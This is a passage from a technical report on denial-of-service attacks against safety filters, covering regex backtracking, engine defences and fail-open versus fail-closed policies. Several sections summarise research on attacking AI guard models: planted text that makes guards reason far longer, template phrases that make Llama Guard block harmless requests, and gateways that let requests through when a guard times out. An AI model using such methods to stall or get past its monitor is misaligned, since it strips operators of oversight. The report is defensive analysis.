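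If a normal check takes *s* seconds, a slow one takes *L* seconds and checks arrive every *a* seconds, one slow check delays about (*L* − *s*)/(*a* − *s*) others. The delays grow quickly as the guard gets busier. If checks arrive every 0.75 seconds, the same slow check delays about 196 others, adding a combined wait of about 48 minutes.

At the original rate of one check per second, the queue never clears if more than about one check in 74 is slow. Real servers can usually process several checks at once, so one slow check rarely stops everything, but enough slow checks at the same time can still use all of the server's capacity.

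### Text that prolongs the guard's reasoning

Zhou and colleagues showed that an attacker can cause such slow checks by putting text in material an agent reads. They assumed the attacker can publish a web page, file or message but can't see the guard model's instructions, choose the agent's task or force the agent to read the text. They used an automated search to find texts that made a guard model continue its safety analysis far longer than necessary. The attack can succeed even if the guard eventually gives the right verdict.

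They searched for these texts mainly on one open guard model, TS-Guard-8B, and then tested eight models on three sets of agent tasks. The tasks covered ordinary tool use, a range of safety risks and openly harmful requests. To separate the attack's effect from that of simply having more to read, the researchers compared the length of the guard's reasoning with its reasoning on harmless text of the same length:

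| Model used as the guard | Increase in reasoning length | Longest reasoning (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard-8B | 40 to 50 times | 47,736 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19 to 26 times | 521,697 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40 to 63 times | 80,803 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15 to 24 times | 38,644 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 13 to 34 times | 56,117 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17 to 28 times | 61,981 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17 to 24 times | 19,987 |
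| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 to 24 times | 28,872 |

The paper summarizes this as 13 to 63 times more tokens, although it measured characters. The texts were found using TS-Guard-8B, one of the eight models in the table, and they also worked on the other seven. Some models fell into loops that only the limit on output length stopped, so the ratios depend partly on the limit the researchers chose.

The ratio alone doesn't show how long a user would wait. Qwen3.5-9B had one of the smaller increases, but it normally wrote about 20,000 characters per check, so its longest analysis was more than 500,000 characters long.

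Six earlier methods for making language models write too much had almost no effect on guard models. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best of them lengthened the reasoning by 1.2 times, compared with 27.7 times for the new method. Zhou and colleagues explain that the earlier methods mostly try to draw a model into unrelated work, which a guard model tends to inspect rather than carry out. For example, *RECUR* (2026) reports that its method cut the output rate of general reasoning models by about 90% in a simulation, but the method lengthened the guard's reasoning by only 1.16 times.

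That comparison is weaker than the main result. It used only one guard model, and the researchers could only partly reproduce two of the six methods, including RECUR, because the code was not public.

Two of the eight models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024. Commercial guards have since moved to newer models. For example, the guard in the coding agent Claude Code now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. No independent replication of the study appears to have been published by early December 2026, so its ratios are good evidence of a weakness but don't reliably estimate how badly current guards would do.

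### Delays in complete agent systems

Zhou and colleagues also tested the attack in four complete agent systems, adapting the text to each one:

| System | Average increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, a coding agent | 25.9 times the tokens | 36.3 times the tokens |
| LangGraph, several agents working together | 10.3 times the delay | 148 times the delay |
| BrowserGym, a web agent | 27.6 times the delay | 131 times the delay |
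| OSWorld, a desktop agent | 14.4 times the delay | Not given separately |

The averages for OpenHands and LangGraph are for the place where planted text had the largest average effect. The figure of 148 times comes from a single LangGraph check that took 730.8 seconds, or more than 12 minutes. Results varied with the subject of the task, from an average of 12.3 times the tokens in healthcare to 1.3 times in law. An operator can therefore expect occasional extreme delays, but much shorter ones in most cases.

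The LangGraph tests included a shared guard much like the one in the queueing example. A supervising agent gave tasks to four workers, and a single guard checked their messages one at a time. When only one worker had read the attacker's text, the amount of work the system completed in a given time (its throughput) fell by 23.3%, and the other workers waited 113 to 146 seconds. An attacker therefore doesn't have to reach every agent to slow them all down.

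The attack lengthened the average check from 1.28 to 35.28 seconds. The web agent still completed four of ten shopping tasks when given no time limit, compared with five before the attack. With only ten tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The coding results are less certain. The paper describes 20 tasks, but its summary table counts only three for each place where the researchers planted text. The paper also estimates that guarding one coding task could take more than 59 minutes instead of 138 seconds. The longer time appears to be calculated rather than measured, because it is almost exactly 138 seconds multiplied by 25.9.

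The desktop agent's guard, ShieldAgent, resisted the attack text because it had been trained to write only a brief analysis. To get the increase in the table, the researchers also had to force the model to continue past its normal stopping point, which an attacker who can only publish text couldn't ordinarily do. This result is therefore better evidence that training a guard to be brief helps than that the attack works on every kind of guard.

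### Defences that researchers have tested

Zhou and colleagues tried screening the guard's input with a classifier that detects prompt injection, which is text planted to give a model new instructions. The classifier gave their texts a probability below 0.001 of being an injection, compared with 1.0 for familiar injections. The researchers expect filters that look for forbidden words or strange wording to miss the texts too, because they are fluent and resemble ordinary safety analysis. However, they tested only one classifier, and it had not been trained to recognize this attack.

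A token limit stops the runaway computation. But the guard may reach the limit before it gives a verdict, and it then has to fail open or fail closed.

Choosing a more capable guard model is not a reliable defence. The researchers also argue that such models do worse because they follow the attacker's text more faithfully, but their results don't consistently support this. In the web test, GPT-4o-mini slowed down by a factor of 27.6, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 slowed down by a factor of only 6.9.

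Other researchers have developed ways to detect runaway reasoning as it happens. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) tested a separate monitor on two small reasoning models under two earlier attacks, using 100 questions. In most cases the monitor stopped the models before their output reached its normal length. That saves computation, but a guard model stopped this early may not have given a verdict. A monitor also has to process the output of the model it watches, so it needs limits of its own.

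*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) proposes RADAR, a method that intervenes when a model's reasoning becomes repetitive or excessively reflective. It checks for this by examining the model's attention, meaning which earlier parts of the text the model draws on as it writes. RADAR could be more precise than a fixed limit because it is designed to leave useful reflection alone. But it needs access to the model's internal workings, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

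Some protection would be useful even without attackers. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that reasoning models sometimes write long, repetitive analyses of problems as simple as 2 + 3.

### Is there an equivalent of a linear-time engine?

Runaway reasoning resembles ReDoS in that a short text can cause far more work than its length suggests. The increase is usually much smaller than with an exponential pattern, but a guard model is slow to begin with. A fiftyfold slowdown that would be imperceptible in a check lasting a few microseconds turns a 0.6-second check into a 30-second one.

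The larger difference is in the available repairs. The owner of a slow pattern without backreferences can switch to a linear-time engine, which limits the work and matches exactly the same texts. Free-form reasoning has no known repair with a comparable guarantee. A token limit ensures that the model stops, but it may stop before reaching a verdict, or reach a different verdict than it would have after a longer analysis.

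A guard can avoid the problem by writing only its verdict, without any reasoning. Uber's guard, described in *Persona Guardrail*, produces a single token meaning "allow" or "block." The server also rejects inputs over a length limit before the model runs. About 2.1% of Uber's traffic exceeded that limit. Roughly 93% of a typical input is instructions shared across many requests, so the server can reuse its earlier processing of that part.

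Uber tested this guard on a single AI processor, at loads from 5 to 50 checks a second. The median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds. The time within which 99% of checks finished rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds. Uber reports that in production the guard wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows less than 2% of those it should block. But the guard checks only users' requests and agents' final answers, and Uber did not test attacks planted in material that an agent reads while working.

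Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guard that first answers yes or no in a single token, then runs a second check with written reasoning only if the first answer is to block. The first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. However, the share of dangerous actions that the guard missed in a small set of real cases rose from 6.6% to 17%.

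This guard also receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not the files and web pages the agent reads, so text planted in a web page can't reach it directly. To prolong its reasoning, an attacker would have to get the agent to copy the text into an action that the first check then flagged. A separate detector does read the files and pages, so it needs a limit on how much work it does.

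Zhou and colleagues tested OpenHands because they could not test commercial coding agents, whose guards' output isn't public. In OpenHands, one model both chooses an action and judges its risk. The researchers say Claude Code has the same design, but Anthropic describes a separate guard model, so the OpenHands results don't carry over directly to Claude Code.

*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) presents CoLaGuard, a guard that reasons through internal numerical states instead of words. It was 12.9 times faster and used 22.4 times fewer tokens than a guard that wrote out its reasoning. Fixing the maximum number of internal steps in advance would also limit how long an attacker could make this kind of guard reason.

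### Making a guard block harmless requests

A guard that responds promptly can still make a service unavailable by blocking legitimate users. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied how an attacker could cause this deliberately. Many programs for using language models put each request into a prompt template, a standard text stored in a configuration file. If an attacker adds a short phrase to the template, the guard may judge every request that uses it unsafe.

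The researchers searched for phrases that made guards block harmless questions, programming problems and other ordinary requests. Adding a phrase of about 30 characters to the end of each request made Meta's Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of them. The phrases could look like meaningless strings of words, so a user who glanced at a prompt template containing one might not notice anything dangerous.

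That result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker knows the guard's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. If the service uses Llama Guard 3 unchanged, the attacker can download them from Meta, but the parameters of many commercial models are secret.

The attacker also has to change the user's template, which is much harder. They might exploit a flaw in the user's software or persuade the user to install a malicious template. Someone who can change files on a user's computer can often do worse than block requests, although Zhang and colleagues point out that this attack is harder to notice than shutting the program down. The attack also affects only people who use the altered template, so the threat is much narrower than disabling the guard for everyone.

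Without the parameters, an attacker can still test phrases by sending requests and watching the responses. The percentages below are the share of harmless requests blocked, depending on where the phrase appeared:

| Target | Did the attacker know the parameters? | End of request | Beginning | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Yes | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
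| GPT-3.5 | No | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | No | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

For the two GPT models, the test measured refusals by the model itself rather than by a separate guard. Phrases found on Llama Guard 3 worked poorly on very different models. They caused the related Llama Guard 2 to block 65.8% of requests, but GPT-4o refused only 0.7%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted because it reasons before answering. But GPT-4o has no separate reasoning stage, so this result doesn't show that reasoning guards would resist. All the models in the study are now old, and newer ones could be either more or less vulnerable.

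Attackers without access to a template can also cause false alarms by planting text. In Zhou and colleagues' coding tests, OpenHands rated no action as high risk before the attack. After it read some of the attackers' files, it rated ordinary actions as medium and high risk, which would have blocked legitimate work. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

Limits on time or tokens don't help against wrongful blocking, because the guard finishes normally. Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences against adversarial text, one of which makes random changes to the input. Both reduced the attack's success, but with them the guard caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. Finding the phrase in the template and deleting it is a better fix. Users may not know to look there, so the researchers advise checking the whole path of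 a request when an unusual number of requests fail.

For an agent, the damage from wrongful blocks depends partly on whether a person is available to take over. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An attacker who caused enough false alarms would therefore slow down a session with a user present, but if nobody is there to ask, the program stops.

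## Which defences limit the damage, and what do they cost?

The most thorough defence against slow patterns is a better matching engine, because it protects every pattern, including those nobody has checked. Rewriting a pattern fixes only that pattern. A limit on length or time can cut slow matching short but doesn't remove it.

### Linear-time engines

An engine based on Thompson's method follows every possible match at once, so no text can make it backtrack catastrophically. The best known is RE2, which Google has used since 2006. According to Google's *RE2, a regular expression library*, RE2's main goal is safety, even when untrusted users supply the patterns. It keeps parsing, compilation and matching within a memory budget that the operator can set. It also avoids recursive procedure calls, which can exhaust the stack when a pattern is deeply nested. According to docs.rs' *Crate regex*,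 the usual pattern library for the programming language Rust has a similar guarantee on time, with the worst case proportional to the size of the pattern times the length of the text.

Neither engine supports backreferences or look-around. A look-around checks the text before or after a point without including it in the match. For example, a pattern can use one to match a number only if the word "dollars" follows it.

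Microsoft's .NET platform added a linear-time mode in 2022. This mode lacks look-around and atomic groups (Fujinami and Hasuo, 2024, *Efficient Matching with Memoization for Regexes with Look-around and Atomic Grouping*). An atomic group discards its remaining alternatives as soon as one matches. According to *Linear Matching of JavaScript Regular Expressions* (2023), the .NET engine's matching time is linear in the length of the text but not in the size of the pattern, which matters if outsiders can supply patterns.

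Most patterns don't use the features that linear-time engines lack. Davis, Servant and Lee (2021) report in *Using Selective Memoization to Defeat Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS)* that up to 5% of general-purpose patterns use them, and about 2.5% of Snort's patterns use backreferences. A filter's owner could therefore move most rules to a linear-time engine and keep a backtracking engine, with strict limits, for the rest.

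Moving the rules to another engine still takes work, because engines interpret some patterns differently. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a comparison of eight programming languages that found 25% of patterns differed in meaning or speed between languages. Few developers test their patterns thoroughly, so they may not notice a change.

Two engines can also both find a match in the same text but return different parts of it. Fujinami and Hasuo point out that a backtracking engine returns one of many possible matches, depending on the order in which it tries them, and a replacement engine may return another. This makes no difference to a rule that only allows or blocks a request, but a rule that hides card numbers in a log could hide the wrong characters.

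A linear-time engine isn't always faster on ordinary text. According to Regular-Expressions.info, RE2 can be slower than backtracking engines at finding matches for complex patterns. But it can't become catastrophically slow when there is no match.

After its 2019 outage, Cloudflare decided that switching regular expression engines was worthwhile. Graham-Cumming gave the company less than a month to move to RE2 or Rust's library. It chose RE2, according to Davis, Servant and Lee, and later moved its firewall to Rust's library.

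Researchers are finding ways to support some of the missing features. *RE#* (2024) describes an engine that handles look-around without backtracking, and EPFL's *Adding linear-time lookbehinds to RE2* explains how Google's engine can support conditions on the preceding text. Backreferences remain a much harder problem.

### Memoization in a backtracking engine

Smith and colleagues used memoization for the conditions of Snort's rules, and Davis, Servant and Lee later used it inside the pattern matcher. The engine records each combination of state and text position from which it has failed, so it never tries the same combination twice. On a string of twenty x's, an engine running `.*.*=.*` then looks for the equals sign 21 times from the first starting point instead of 231. It returns the same match as before for ordinary patterns, so nobody has to convert the rules.

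Full memoization uses one bit of memory for each state at each point in the text. A quarter of the patterns that the researchers examined had 33 states or more. With 33 states, a text of 20,000 characters needs about 83 kilobytes, and one of ten million characters needs about 41 megabytes. The list in Thompson's method would have at most 33 entries for either text. Full memoization could therefore turn an attack on processor time into an attack on memory.

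Davis, Servant and Lee reduced their engine's memory use by recording only some of the states, such as those that a match can reach by more than one route, and by storing a long run of identical entries as a single entry.

In tests on 48,505 slow patterns from real software, the number of steps always grew in proportion to the length of the text. Recording fewer states cut the memory for the median pattern by about a factor of ten. Compressing the record as well reportedly kept memory use constant for 90% of the patterns, but this was measured only on texts of 20 kilobytes.

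Berglund, van der Merwe and le Roux (2026), in *Selective Memoization for Efficient Backtracking Regular Expression Matching*, reduce the record further by recording only the smallest set of states that includes at least one from every loop that reads text. On 440,079 patterns, their method never stored more entries than either of two earlier methods. It took only slightly more steps on average, but in one case it took roughly ten times as many as one of the earlier methods.

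Memoization is easy to get wrong for patterns with look-around. An ordinary success ends the search, so the engine needs to record only failures. But a successful look-around is one step in a longer match, and the engine may need its result again. Fujinami and Hasuo found that the 2021 prototype could return wrong matches for such patterns. Their corrected method also records successes, and they prove that it runs in linear time. In a filter, a wrong match can be worse than a slow one, because an attack may get through unnoticed.

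Backreferences can still make matching slow even with memoization, because the engine has to record what each group captured as well as the state and the position in the text. If the pattern refers back to *k* groups, the time can grow as *n*^(2 + 2*k*), the fourth power for one group and the sixth for two. In the researchers' collection, 98% of patterns with backreferences referred to at most two groups. Most of those groups had a fixed width, which lowers the exponent.

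### Rewriting the pattern

The owner of a slow pattern can often remove the ambiguity by hand. In `.*.*=.*`, the second star adds nothing, so `.*=.*` matches exactly the same texts. If a rule only has to report whether a text contains an equals sign, the pattern `=` is enough. A plain backtracking engine without shortcuts makes the following number of tests to reject a text with no equals sign:

| Pattern | 20 characters | 10,000 characters |
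|---|---|---|
| `.*.*=.*` | 1,771 | about 167 billion |
| `.*=.*` | 231 | about 50 million |
| `=` | 21 | 10,001 |

The first rewrite still takes quadratic time because the engine retries the match from every character. The second avoids this but changes which text the engine reports as the match. A rule that blocks requests would still work, but one that deletes the matched text would now delete only the equals sign.

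Atomic groups are another common repair, because they stop the engine from returning to alternatives it has not tried. They can also change which texts match. Fujinami and Hasuo give the example of the pattern "a or ab, then c", which matches the text abc. If the choice between a and ab is in an atomic group, the engine takes a, discards ab and fails because the next letter is b, not c.

Automatic repair is less reliable than these small examples suggest. Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools*, tested a repair tool called RegexScalpel on three collections of patterns. They judged a pattern vulnerable by combining the verdicts of five detectors, then checked the repaired version the same way:

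| Collection | Vulnerable patterns | Tool suggested a repair | Repair passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code before a security fix | 61 | 26 | 13 |
| Code after a security fix | 36 | 36 | 19 |
| RegexLib, a public pattern library | 440 | 339 | 332 |
| Total | 537 | 401 | 364 |

About two thirds of the vulnerable patterns therefore got a repair that passed. But passing is only moderate evidence of safety, because the detectors often disagree. Of the 1,411 patterns they flagged, 1,051 were flagged by only one detector, and only 5 were flagged by all five detectors.

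A repair that passes may also change what the pattern matches. RegexScalpel often limits a repetition to 500, so a filter could miss a text with 501 repetitions. It often adds anchors, which tie the match to the beginning or end of the text, so a rule meant to find a word anywhere might find it only in those positions. Mahassadi and colleagues did not count how many repairs changed a pattern's meaning, but they advise developers not to rely on repair tools alone.

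If each of the first two stars in `.*.*=.*` is limited to 500 characters, the engine can still make 501 × 501 = 251,001 tests from a single starting point, or roughly 2.5 billion tests across a text of 10,000 characters.

### Limits on length, steps and time

Limiting the length of the text works well if matching time grows as a low power of the length, but hardly helps if it grows exponentially. The times below assume a computer that makes 100 million tests a second. The pattern with cubic matching time is `.*.*=.*`, tried from every starting point, and the one with exponential matching time is `(aa*)*b`, tried only from the first. Neither text matches.

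| Longest text allowed | Cubic pattern | Exponential pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 20 characters | under 1 ms | 0.01 seconds |
| 30 characters | under 1 ms | 11 seconds |
| 40 characters | under 1 ms | 3 hours |
| 1,000 characters | 1.7 seconds | practically forever |
| 8,000 characters | 14 minutes | practically forever |

To keep every match under a second, the filter could accept at most 841 characters with the cubic pattern but only 26 with the exponential one. A computer ten times as fast would raise those limits to about 1,800 and 29. Few filters can refuse texts of 30 characters, so an exponential pattern needs a different defence.

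A limit on steps or time cuts off a slow match however quickly the work grows. A time limit is easier for an operator to understand, but the same match can finish on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. A step limit is more predictable, though it doesn't translate directly into seconds.

Davis, Servant and Lee call setting either limit a "Goldilocks" problem. If the limit is too tight, the engine abandons harmless matches, and if it is too loose, an attacker can still cause moderate delays. Bhuiyan and colleagues found in experiments on a server that delays of less than a second can be enough to do damage. If a filter stops each match after a tenth of a second, ten slow matches a second still keep a processor core fully occupied. The filter therefore also needs a limit on the total work for each request and each sender.

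When a limit stops a match early, the filter still has no verdict on the input. This is the main weakness of such limits in a filter, and Liu and colleagues used it to get malicious packets past Snort.

Some researchers have tried to detect attacks by looking for unusual use of processor time and memory instead of setting a fixed limit. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite one such system that wrongly flagged 1.3% of normal requests and missed 0.4% of attacks. At that rate, a service with a million normal requests a day would get about 13,000 false alarms daily.

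### Patterns from customers and other outsiders

If outsiders can supply patterns, a linear-time engine also needs a limit on the size of the compiled pattern, because a short pattern can compile into a very large one. Documentation on pub.dev for a version of RE2 gives a 17-character example that specifies a million repetitions of one letter. With a size limit set, the library rejects it. One of Rust's pattern libraries has such a limit on by default, according to its source code on codebrowser.dev. These limits also block some legitimate patterns with large repetition counts. An engine whose compiler uses recursion needs a limit on nesting as well, as Go's did.

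The best time to apply these limits is when the customer saves the pattern. The customer then sees the error and can correct the pattern before the filter relies on it. Saving the compiled form also avoids recompiling the pattern for every text.

Compiling and matching each supplied pattern in a separate worker process protects the rest of the filter if a limit fails. The operating system kills any worker that uses too much time or memory. Unlike a deadline inside the matcher, this also protects the filter from crashes and problems during compilation.

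If the system had killed each of the four workers in Red Hat's detector after one second, an attacker would have had to send four slow requests every second to keep the detector disabled, which would have been easier to notice and block. Workers take time to start and need their own memory, and the filter has to copy each text to them. If customers share the workers, one customer can still delay the others, so a large service may need a separate group of workers for each customer.

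A service can avoid most of these problems by not accepting patterns from customers. Customers instead choose from patterns the service has tested, such as those for card numbers and email addresses. The service can also let them enter plain words and treat every character literally, so that an asterisk matches only an asterisk. But a hospital with an unusual format for patient numbers would then have to ask the service to add a pattern.

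### Tests that measure processor time

A rule set needs performance tests because a rule can give correct answers and still take too long to run, as Cloudflare found in 2019. The tests should include texts that almost match a rule, since those are usually the slowest to check.

Testing a pattern on inputs of several lengths shows how quickly its processor time grows. If doubling the length doubles the time, growth is linear. If the time rises by a factor of about four, growth is quadratic, and a factor of about eight means it is cubic. With an exponential pattern, twenty more characters can multiply the time by a million, so the test itself needs a time limit.

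The test has to use the same engine, settings and text transformations as the live filter. Otherwise it can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm, as four of the five 2019 reports about ModSecurity's rules did. Detectors can suggest inputs to try, but neither testing a finite set of inputs nor releasing a rule in stages proves that the rule is safe.

These tests take some computing time, and someone has to write a near-miss for each rule. Doing this for several thousand rules is substantial work, but Cloudflare had to inspect 3,868 rules by hand after its outage.

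### What languages and firewalls offer

Most major programming languages now have some protection, but it is often partial or switched off. The table is based on Bhuiyan and colleagues' review, published in 2025:

| Language | Protection in the standard engine | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Go, Rust | Linear-time engine | Yes |
| Ruby | Memoization since 2022, and an available time limit | Memoization only |
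| Java | Partial memoization | Yes |
| Perl | Partial memoization and a step limit | Yes |
| PHP | Step limit | Yes |
| C# (.NET) | Time limit since 2012, linear-time mode since 2022 | No |
| JavaScript (Node.js) | Linear-time engine since 2020, for patterns it supports | No |
| Python | None | No |

Protection that is on by default can still have gaps. Berglund and colleagues report that Java's memoization leaves out inner loops, so some patterns with nested repetition remain catastrophic. Bhuiyan and colleagues still measured exponential matching in Ruby, although Mahassadi and colleagues write that its new matcher makes ReDoS impossible. Ruby also turns off memoization for patterns with features such as backreferences.

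Adding protection to an existing engine takes a moderate amount of programming. Ruby's developers added about 1,100 lines of code for memoization and a time limit, while .NET's linear-time engine took about 5,400. Maintainers of four backtracking engines told Davis, Servant and Lee that they were interested in memoization but worried about memory use and slower ordinary matches.

Firewalls vary in the same way. Cloudflare's uses a linear-time engine, while ModSecurity 2 and Snort have relied on backtracking with limits. Python's standard engine gives guardrails no protection, as Red Hat's detector and Giskard's testing tool showed, so developers have to add a limit or use another engine.

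### Which defence fits which attacker?

None of these defences reliably stops an attacker who controls the filter's settings, because that attacker may be able to turn them off. Protection against such an attacker depends on restricting who can change the settings and sandboxing any rules that contain code.

| Defence | Attacker controls only the text | Attacker supplies the pattern | Attacker controls the rules or settings |
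|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-time engine | Prevents catastrophic backtracking | Prevents it, but needs a limit on pattern size | Fails if the attacker can change the engine |
| Memoization | Prevents it for most patterns, at a cost in memory | Needs limits on memory and backreferences | Fails if the attacker can turn it off |
| Rewriting patterns | Fixes only the patterns that someone has found | Little use, because each pattern is new | No protection |
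| Limit on text length | Helps with quadratic and cubic patterns | Little use against exponential patterns | Attacker can raise it |
| Limit on steps or time | Shortens each match but may leave no verdict | Same, and may not cover compilation | Attacker can raise it |
| Limits on compiled size and nesting | Not relevant | Prevent exhaustion during compilation | Attacker can raise them |
| Workers that the system can kill | Contain delays and crashes | Contain them, including during compilation | Contain rule code only if the worker has few rights |
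| Choosing from tested patterns | Helps if the tests were good | Removes the attacker's access to patterns | Attacker can change the list |
| Performance tests | Find many slow rules before release | Useful if they run on every new pattern | Catch accidents, but an intruder can skip them |

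## Should traffic pass or stop when the filter fails?

A limit on time or steps ends a slow check, but the filter still has to handle the request, normally by allowing or blocking it. An unfinished check doesn't support either choice, so the filter's owner has to choose a default in advance. The same applies to a guard model that reaches its token limit before giving a verdict. If nobody chooses, the outcome depends on how the code was written. For example, a program that blocks a request only when a pattern matches will allow the request if it abandons the match.

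If a filter fails open, a flaw that seemed to affect only availability can also remove protection, as in the bypass that Red Hat warned of. Failing closed prevents this, but it lets an attacker who can stop the filter stop the whole service.

### When letting traffic through is the better choice

Failing open makes the most sense if the service can do without the filter for a while. Most websites can put up with extra bots for a few hours, but when Cloudflare's bot filter failed in November 2025, it also kept out real people. In its plan of December 2025, Cloudflare concluded that when the bot module failed, its main software should have let visitors pass with a "passable classification," meaning a reasonable default score, instead of dropping traffic.

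Cloudflare's old proxy kept running during that outage, but its default score of zero made some customers' websites turn real visitors away. An operator therefore has to check what each later rule will do with a default score.

Under the policy Cloudflare described in May 2026, a product first falls back to its last working configuration. If it can't use that, it fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Cloudflare's engineers decided this separately for each kind of failure they reviewed. For the bot filter, they chose to let traffic through as a last resort, which the company calls "a much better outcome than downtime." That reasoning is convincing for a bot filter, and the company doesn't claim that it holds for all its products.

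### When stopping is the better choice

Failing closed makes the most sense when mistakes are hard to undo. A website's owner can delete spam that got through, but may never be able to reverse a payment, a database deletion or a password leak. An agent can also often wait. If its filter stops working for ten minutes, it can usually delete old files once the filter is back, but if it deletes the wrong files unchecked, nobody may be able to restore them.

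Penserai's *llm guardrails* says that Acteon, a small project's gateway for actions, denies an action by default if the language model evaluating it times out or returns an error.

Cloudflare's login product, Access, effectively failed closed in November 2025. This locked employees out of their companies' internal applications, which was a nuisance, but letting strangers in would have been much worse.

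Stopping can also do harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving records between two systems may leave both in a bad state. If a filter screens messages to a crisis line for abuse, refusing every message during a failure would probably be worse than delivering some abusive ones. The operator has to compare the harm of wrongly passing with the harm of wrongly stopping for each kind of request or action.

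### Why an old configuration doesn't stop a hostile request

A filter that fails stale keeps working with the previous version of its rules or data, which avoids the choice between failing open and failing closed. This suits an update that the filter can't load, such as Cloudflare's oversized file. The previous file was only minutes old and would have detected nearly the same bots. But the filter lacks whatever the update was supposed to add, which matters more if that was an urgent rule against a new attack.

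The filter also has to detect that the new configuration is bad. A filter that returns to its old rules only after a loading error would have kept Cloudflare's 2019 rule and CrowdStrike's 2024 rule, since both loaded normally. Detecting such rules requires monitoring after the update, as in a staged release.

A hostile request can make a filter fail even if its configuration has not changed. The slow pattern may have been in the rule set for ten years, so the last working configuration may contain it too. If the filter restarts with that configuration and receives the same text, it will crash again. Reverting to older rules helps only if the slow pattern is a recent addition.

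ModSecurity 3 can download rules from a remote server. If a download fails, the filter can either abort, which is the default, or issue a warning, according to ModSecurity's *Reference Manual (v3.x)*.

### A firewall rule that reaches its matching limit

ModSecurity's engine only records that a match exceeded the limit, so a separate rule determines whether the request is blocked. ModSecurity's recommended configuration file sets the limit at 1,000 and includes a rule that denies the request, so the recommended policy is to fail closed. But the same file starts the firewall in detection-only mode to avoid disrupting a new site, so the rule can't deny anything until the operator turns on blocking.

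The rule may also run too early to catch some errors. ModSecurity processes a request in phases and, within each phase, runs the rules in the order they appear in the configuration. The Core Rule Set usually comes after the recommended settings, so if one of its rules reaches the limit later in the same phase, the error check has apparently already run and the request may pass. Operators should test this on their own installation and, if necessary, can add a second copy of the check after the Core Rule Set.

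OWASP CRS's *CRS Documentation* leaves engine settings to ModSecurity's recommended file, which denies a request when a regular expression match exceeds its work limit. Folini (2016), in *Including OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, a tutorial by a project member, also denies the request but raises the limit to 100,000. Debian raised the limit to the same value in its ModSecurity package. Fewer legitimate requests reach the higher limit, but hostile text can make each match take up to a hundred times as much work.

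Liferay, which makes software for company websites, also advises raising the limits. Its support article describes a case in which a browser triggered the error by requesting the site's own JavaScript files.

In 2019, the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set project advised operators under attack to find which rules the hostile text slows down and temporarily disable only those. More than 150 other rules would probably still be active. In the project's view, the worst response was to abandon the firewall altogether. Disabling one rule is a limited way of failing open, and the operator knows which protection is missing. The attacker may work it out too, so the rule shouldn't stay off for long.

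ModSecurity's recommended settings treat oversized requests and responses differently. The firewall rejects a request that is too long, since an attacker could otherwise hide something in the part it doesn't inspect. If a response is too long, the firewall inspects the beginning and lets the rest through. The settings file calls this "somewhat less secure," but it doesn't break legitimate pages. The manual adds that an attacker who controls a response could compress or encrypt stolen data anyway, so inspecting the whole response would not reliably prevent a leak.

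The OWASP Core Rule Set's maintainers made the opposite choice about a related risk: by default, they leave on response rules that block pages that seem to leak information. An attacker may be able to exploit these rules by posting a comment that makes the firewall block a blog post for every reader. The maintainers warn operators about this, but they consider leaks and web shells (programs that intruders use to control a server) more damaging.

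### What guardrail products do when a check times out

Makers of AI guardrails don't agree on whether traffic should pass by default when a filter fails. The gateway LiteLLM can send conversations to Cygnal, a guard from Gray Swan that scores them for violations. According to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, by default the gateway waits up to 30 seconds, and if it gets no usable score in that time, it logs the failure and lets the request through.

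The same gateway fails closed with another guard. According to LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*, if LiteLLM can't reach this guard, it returns an error instead of sending unchecked content to the model. An operator who installs both guards and keeps the defaults has one that fails open and one that fails closed.

LangWatch, another gateway, fails closed by default. It allows 5 seconds to check a request or response and 50 milliseconds for each piece of a streamed answer, and its documentation says an unfinished check "is not a pass." Customers can choose to fail open, which LangWatch suggests for low-stakes traffic where hiding personal data is desirable but not essential.

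Fiddler has separate settings for two kinds of failure. By default, the gateway blocks the request if it can't reach Fiddler's service, but lets it through if the service responds and one of its internal checks has timed out.

TrueFoundry's gateway used to let requests through whenever a guardrail failed, according to a November 2025 version of TrueFoundry's *guardrails overview*. By July 2026 TrueFoundry offered three strategies:

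| Strategy | The guardrail finds a violation | The guardrail fails |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce | Block | Block |
| Enforce But Ignore On Error | Block | Let through |
| Audit | Let through and log | Let through |

The company recommends starting with Audit, then blocking violations but ignoring errors, and using full enforcement where strict compliance is necessary.

Microsoft's *Content filtering*, in a version from October 2024, describes the filter for OpenAI's models on Azure, the company's cloud service. If the filter was down or too slow, Azure completed the request without it. The response carried the usual success code, with an error message further inside, so an application that checked only the code would have treated unfiltered text as filtered.

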